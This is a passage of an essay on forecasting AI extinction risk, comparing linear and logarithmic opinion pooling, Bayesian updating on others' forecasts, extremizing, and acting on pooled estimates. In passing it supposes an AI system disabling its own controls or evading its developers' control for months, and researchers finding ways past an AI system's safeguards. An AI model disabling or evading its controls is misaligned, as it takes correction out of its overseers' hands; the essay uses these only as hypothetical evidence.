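On some questions about AI, such as whether a parliament will pass a law by next summer, superforecasters' track record is almost as good a reason to adopt their estimate as a weather forecaster's is for tomorrow's rain. It is a much weaker reason on extinction. So it makes more sense to decide whether to defer question by question than to pick people to defer to. *In defence of epistemic modesty* contains a similar suggestion, that a person can work out for herself which considerations matter and how they connect, and then take the probabilities from others.

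If Carlsmith took the superforecasters' 5% for the fifth of his six steps and kept his own 2021 numbers for the rest, his total would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. Changing any other single step would make much less difference. The fifth step concerns whether people lose control for good once AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. If the answer depends mainly on how governments and companies react to a disaster, the question resembles ones on which superforecasters have excellent scores. But it may depend on whether anyone can stop a system that plans better than people do, and nobody has a score on anything like that.

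## How can one's own estimate be combined with an aggregate?

Someone who treats the superforecasters as advisers still has to combine 20% and 0.4% into one estimate. The obvious way is to average them, but different methods of averaging give very different answers when one probability is this small.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Let *p* be her own estimate, *q* the aggregate, and *w* the share of the weight she gives to the aggregate. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

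pooled probability = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *q*.

With equal weights, this gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 10.2%.

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

ln(pooled odds) = (1 − *w*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *w* × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

Her 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 0.4% corresponds to odds of about 0.004. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.004016) ≈ 0.0317. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds gives a probability of 0.0317/1.0317 ≈ 3.1%.

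| Weight on the superforecasters | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The formula matters as much as the weight here, though people who argue about deference mostly argue about the weight. Raising the weight on the superforecasters from 50% to 80% divides the linear result by 2.4, while switching to the logarithmic formula with equal weights divides it by 3.3. A linear pool would give the same 3.1% only if she gave the superforecasters 86% of the weight.

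The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling hardly matters on ordinary questions. Forecasts of 30% and 60% combine to 45% in a linear pool and 44.5% in a logarithmic one. The results differ much more when one forecast is many times the other, because the linear pool then depends almost entirely on the larger one. If the superforecasters had said 0.04% instead of 0.4%, the equal-weight linear pool would fall only from 10.2% to 10.0%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 3.1% to 1.0%.

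### The case for each formula

Statisticians have long disagreed about how to combine estimates. By 1986, there were enough competing methods for Genest and Zidek to classify them in *Combining Probability Distributions*, and Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) still find in *Opinion Pooling* that no single method works for every occasion.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out the best-known mathematical argument for the linear formula. Suppose a group wants its probability for each event to depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, and wants to keep any opinion that all its members share. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets both conditions. Dietrich and List regard this as an argument about fair procedure, which suits a committee that has to represent its members. They don't think it shows that linear pooling is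 more accurate, and the person with the 20% estimate doesn't need a procedure that treats both estimates fairly.

Their argument for logarithmic pooling concerns new evidence. Suppose a laboratory catches an AI system disabling its own controls, and both she and the superforecasters think such news has an 80% chance of arriving if extinction is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The news then multiplies both her odds of extinction and theirs by four. With the linear formula, she gets 31.2% if she pools the estimates before updating on the news, but 25.8% if each side updates first. The logarithmic formula gives 11.2% either way, which seems more sensible because the order of her calculations isn't evidence about AI.

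But the linear formula gives two answers only because she kept the weights equal after the news. She had put the chance of such news at 32%, and the superforecasters had put it at about 20%, so her estimate now deserves more weight. If she scales the two weights by these probabilities, hers rises from 50% to 61%, and pooling after the news also gives 31.2%. The logarithmic formula avoids the inconsistency because it doesn't take into account who predicted the news better.

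*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on a forum about rationality, gives other reasons to prefer the linear formula. If one of two sources is right and a person can't tell which, the average of their probabilities is the correct answer. Averaging log odds one event at a time can also break the rules of probability. In the essay's example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. A commenter suggested rescaling the numbers to add up to 100%, but then the answer for one outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

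A single careless source can also distort a logarithmic pool more than a linear one. At equal weights, someone who gives extinction one chance in a billion without much thought would pull her 20% down to 0.0016% in a logarithmic pool, but a linear pool would never take her below 10%. Another commenter replied with a lottery example in which nine people say that a ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning and the tenth says one in ten. The linear average is one in a hundred, which would lead anyone who believed it to waste a lot of money on tickets.

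Averaging log odds did somewhat better than averaging probabilities on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.122 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than the choice of formula did. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130 for log odds and 0.138 for probabilities.

One explanation for this result is that people who have seen more of the relevant news tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a formula that gives extreme forecasts more weight also favors better-informed people. A commenter on the essay simulated forecasters who follow the same developing story but stop at different points, and averaging log odds did better there too. This explanation probably doesn't apply to extinction. Extra information was the smallest part of the superforecasters' advantage in the IARPA tournament, and nothing suggests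 that they said 0.4% because they had more information than the specialists.

If the person with the 20% estimate is mainly unsure whose judgement to trust on this subject, linear pooling suits her. If she thinks both sides are partly right, the logarithmic formula suits her better. She probably believes some of each, so she could reasonably treat 3% and 10% as the ends of a range. She shouldn't calculate both and keep the one she likes.

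### Treating the forecast as evidence

Neither formula takes account of why the superforecasters said 0.4%. A Bayesian would treat their answer like any other piece of evidence and ask how likely they were to give it if the risk were high, and how likely if it were low. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this the supra-Bayesian approach. The rule is

new odds that the risk is high = old odds × (chance of their answer if it is high) / (chance of their answer if it is low).

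Suppose her 20% comes from hesitating between two pictures of AI that she finds equally convincing. In one the risk of extinction is 39%, and in the other it is 1%, which averages to 20%. She thinks that if the risk is really low, there was an 80% chance that superforecasters would put it below 1%. If it is really high, she thinks there was still a 40% chance, because they gave low estimates for nearly every way humanity could die out and may be slow to believe in anything without a precedent. Their answer is then twice as likely if the risk is low. The odds that it is high fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and her estimate becomes

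1/3 × 39% + 2/3 × 1% ≈ 13.7%.

If she gave superforecasters only an 8% chance of missing a high risk, the odds would fall to 1:10 and her estimate to 4.5%. So the size of the update depends on how often superforecasters would say "below 1%" if the danger were real. Asking this is more useful than asking what weight they deserve, because she can look for evidence about it, such as how they judged other unprecedented risks.

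The method is weak because she makes up the 80% and the 40% herself, after learning their answer. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) accepts that this is the correct way to learn from other people's opinions but argues that it is too demanding for anyone to follow. Even with two yes-or-no questions and two advisers who round their answers to the nearest tenth, a fully prepared Bayesian would need opinions about more than 300,000 combinations of facts and answers.

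The method does show how shared errors weaken evidence. Suppose a second group also says less than 1%. If it reached that answer independently and is as reliable as the superforecasters, the odds halve again, to 1:4, and her estimate drops from 13.7% to 8.6%. But suppose there is a 70% chance that the second group repeats the first, because its members read the same reports or share the same habits of thought. The chance of a second low answer is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% if the risk is low and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82% if it is high. Because these chances are so close, her estimate falls only to 12.5%. The same applies within a group, so eighty-nine superforecasters who had debated the subject together for months provide fewer than eighty-nine independent pieces of evidence.

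### When agreement goes beyond both estimates

An average always lies between the estimates that go into it, but the right combined estimate can lie outside that range. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally good colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, but the doctor should become more than 97% sure, because a second person has confirmed the dose.

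Easwaran and colleagues propose a simple rule that allows for this. It multiplies the odds:

new probability = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

The two doctors end up at 99.9%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the rule as effectively adding the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

The rule combines 20% and 0.4% into 0.1%, so after hearing from people who are less worried, she ends up less worried than they are. This happens because the rule takes 50% as the neutral starting point and counts any lower number as evidence against the event. It therefore treats her 20% as evidence that AI is safe, which is not what she meant.

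Easwaran and colleagues correct for this with a shared starting point, the probability everyone would have given before looking into the particulars. Their example is three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny on 80% of days. If each of them says that Saturday has an 80% chance of sun, nobody has learned anything, and they should all stay at 80%. (The uncorrected rule would take them to 98.5%.) For two people, the correction is to divide by the odds of the shared starting point:

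new odds = her odds × their odds / odds of the starting point.

For the running example, everything depends on that starting point:

| Shared starting point for AI extinction | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.4% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

If the starting point is 20%, her own reasoning hasn't moved her from it, so she should adopt the superforecasters' 0.4%. She should keep her 20% if the starting point is 0.4%, because then their reasoning hasn't moved them. For the last row, suppose that, before thinking about AI in particular, any sensible person would give a new technology a one in a thousand chance of wiping out humanity. The superforecasters' 0.4% then means they found AI about four times as dangerous as that. She found it far more dangerous still, and if the two sides had different evidence, combining their findings gives 50%,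 a higher figure than either side's own.

That is not a good reason for her to say 50%, because the two sides had mostly read the same arguments and disagreed about how strong they were. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying only when people's information is private, and logarithmic pooling when it is shared. But the table does show that a low forecast isn't always evidence of safety. Whether it is depends on what the forecasters would have said about a technology they knew nothing about, and nobody seems to have asked them.

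### Extremizing

The formula that won the IARPA tournament extremized its forecasts, meaning it moved them closer to 0% or 100%. This suggests that the person with the 20% estimate should perhaps do the same with her pooled number. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built an aggregator of this kind with a single adjustable number, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people.

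In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why it helps to move an average forecast further from 50%. Random error pushes an average towards 50%, because someone whose best estimate is 98% can be too high by at most 2 points but too low by many more. Each forecaster also keeps her estimate closer to 50% because she knows she has only part of the information. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, the reasons together justify more than 70%.

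Neither explanation applies well to the superforecasters' 0.4%. That figure is a median, and Baron and colleagues note that the effect of random error doesn't occur with medians. The participants had also spent months sharing what they knew, so each had less reason to moderate their estimate.

Extremizing can also give absurd results. Applied to the equal-weight logarithmic pool of 3.1% with a power of 2.5, it gives about 0.02%, a twentieth of the superforecasters' own estimate. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing properly means moving a forecast away from a prior probability, which need not be 50%. For extinction, nobody agrees on the prior. With a smaller power of 1.5, the 3.1% becomes 0.6% if the prior is 50%, 1.7% if it is 10%, and 15% if it is 0.1%. Extremizing could raise or lower her number, depending on an assumption she has no good way to check.

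The usual way to choose the power is to see what would have worked on past questions from the same forecasters, but no questions about extinction have resolved. In the Metaculus results, extremizing by a power of 2.5 improved the average Brier score only slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Sometimes the right correction is to move an average towards the middle instead, a possibility that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines. For a number this close to zero, it seems best not to extremize.

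### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A very low probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument being sound, then

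P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the report's argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

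Serious flaws are not rare. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it was. If colliders did destroy planets, only people on planets that happened to survive would be around to do the analysis.

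The person with the 20% estimate can apply the formula to the superforecasters. If she is 90% sure that their reasoning is sound, and would otherwise go back to her own 20%, the result is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.36%,

or about 2.4%. A mere 10% of doubt has made the estimate six times as high. The same doubt about her own number does very little. If she is 90% sure of her 20% and would otherwise adopt 0.4%, she ends up at 18%. Ord and colleagues stress that their argument matters mainly for very low estimates, because almost any mistake in one of those will turn out to have made it too low.

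This calculation is a linear pool with 90% of the weight on the superforecasters, so anyone who finds it convincing has accepted linear pooling, in which the larger number tends to dominate. The main objection is that any alarming claim then sets a floor. Someone who keeps a 10% doubt and falls back on the alarmist's figure can never go below a tenth of that figure, however good the reassuring argument is. If seven people were each certain of a different apocalypse, treating them all this way would imply about a 52% chance that at least one was right (1 − 0.9⁷).

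Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this worry, that by their argument nobody should even drop a pencil, since nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. They answer that when an action has no plausible way to cause a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings seriously when the possible disaster is large enough, replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This doesn't answer the objection, because the probabilities a prophet claims are far from tiny too.

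The fallback number in the formula should be the chance of extinction if the superforecasters' reasoning is flawed, not the chance if the alarmist is right, because the risk could be small even if their reasoning is flawed. If she falls back on the specialists' 3% instead of her own 20%, the total is about 0.7%. A second, independent argument for safety also lowers the minimum total. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is only 1%, and the total is 0.6% even with her own 20% as the fallback.

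Adjusting for the forecasters' possible errors can also count the same doubt twice. A physicist's report leaves out the chance that the report is wrong, but a good forecaster's 0.4% is meant to cover all her doubts, including the chance that she has misunderstood AI. Some superforecasters might have said 0.01% if they had been sure of their reasoning. Anyone who thinks the superforecasters allowed enough for their own errors shouldn't add another 10% for them.

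### A procedure

She should write down her own estimate, with the date and the exact event, before looking at anyone else's number or as soon as possible afterwards, and note whose opinions have already influenced it. The record prevents the common mistake of averaging her current belief with the superforecasters' figure every time she sees it. That would take her from 20% to 10.2%, then to 5.3%, then to 2.9%, although she learns nothing new after the first time. With her original estimate written down, she can always start again from it and can add a third source properly. Averaging with the superforecasters and then with the specialists' 3% gives 6.6%, the opposite order gives 6.0%, and averaging all three at once gives 7.8%. Easwaran and colleagues treat this dependence on order as an objection to linear averaging, but averaging log odds one source at a time has the same problem, and pooling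 all the estimates at once avoids it with either method.

Next she should split her estimate into steps and compare each with the superforecasters'. Their published answers allow a rough comparison. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% and the chance of extinction at about 18% of that. Sceptics in the 2023 project put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. Combining the two figures would make the chance of catastrophe about 2.4% once such AI exists. The two groups only partly overlap, so this breakdown is only an illustration. The last two columns use equal weights.

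| Step | Her estimate | Superforecasters | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| AI catastrophe, if so | 40% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 21.2% |
| Extinction, if there is a catastrophe | 55% | 18% | 34.1% | 36.5% |
| **All three** | **19.8%** | **0.4%** | **3.5%** | **7.0%** |

Most of the disagreement is in the second row. Pooling by steps also makes the choice of formula matter less. The linear result was 3.3 times the logarithmic one when she pooled the final numbers, but here it is only twice as high, because most of the steps have moderate probabilities, where the two formulas nearly agree.

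She can then weight each step separately, depending on its subject and how far ahead it lies. If she thinks that avoiding a catastrophe depends mostly on how governments and companies respond to early accidents, superforecasters deserve more than half the weight in the second row. Giving them 70% there lowers the logarithmic total to 1.9%. If she thinks it depends mostly on whether engineers can control a system more capable than they are, she might give the superforecasters 30%, which raises the total to 6.1%. Weighting each step separately is a more honest way to argue about the answer than choosing one weight for the whole question.

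If she applies different weights for different subjects to final outcomes, the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%, as Dietrich and List warn. She can avoid this by weighting the estimates for each step and then multiplying, since each row is a separate question that assumes the rows above it. Dietrich and List's companion paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), develops a similar idea, in which a group pools its opinions on the basic premises and derives the rest from them. This method still depends on choosing the right steps, and it leaves out any route to extinction that neither side thought of.

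Finally, she should write down in advance what would change the weights. She might decide to give the superforecasters 70% of the weight in the second row if governments quickly contain the next serious AI accident, and 30% if an AI system evades its developers' control for months. Otherwise, she could easily read whatever happens as support for the number she already has.

### Acting on the result

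She has an estimate of 20% from her own reasoning and a pooled estimate of roughly 3% to 7%. When someone asks what she thinks, she should give both and say which is which. Anyone collecting opinions needs the 20%, because using the pooled estimate would count the superforecasters twice, while anyone asking for advice is better served by the pooled estimate. Elkin and Pettigrew also describe a way to leave a disagreement unresolved by treating the group's opinion as a range. Here the range would run from 0.4% to 20%, which summarizes the dispute accurately but is often too wide to base a decision on.

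She can start by working out how high the risk would have to be to change her decision. Suppose she would leave her job for AI safety work if the chance of extinction were above 1%. The linear and logarithmic results in the table are both above that, as is her own 20%, so she needn't settle which formula is right. She would stay in her job only if she deferred completely or almost completely. If her threshold were 5%, her decision would depend on which formula she used, and she should admit that it is a close call. She would then have some reason to prefer the linear result. If the good she can do is proportional to the risk, and she is unsure which of two estimates is right, the expected benefit depends on their plain average.

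Some decisions call for more caution because other people could make them too. Suppose twenty researchers each discover a way to get past the safeguards of a widely used AI system. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each researcher has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most mistaken in favour of acting. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that each person talk to the others if possible, and otherwise hold back more than their own judgement suggests.

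Changing jobs is not much like this, because if she is wrong about AI, she has lost some years of her career, and nobody else has to live with a decision they would have opposed. But if she is tempted to leak a company's secrets or sabotage its computers because of her 20% estimate, she should act on what the wider group of informed people would support, even if she still believes 20%. The curse applies just as much to people with low estimates. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system and each relies on its own estimate of the risk, the company with the lowest estimate decides for everyone.
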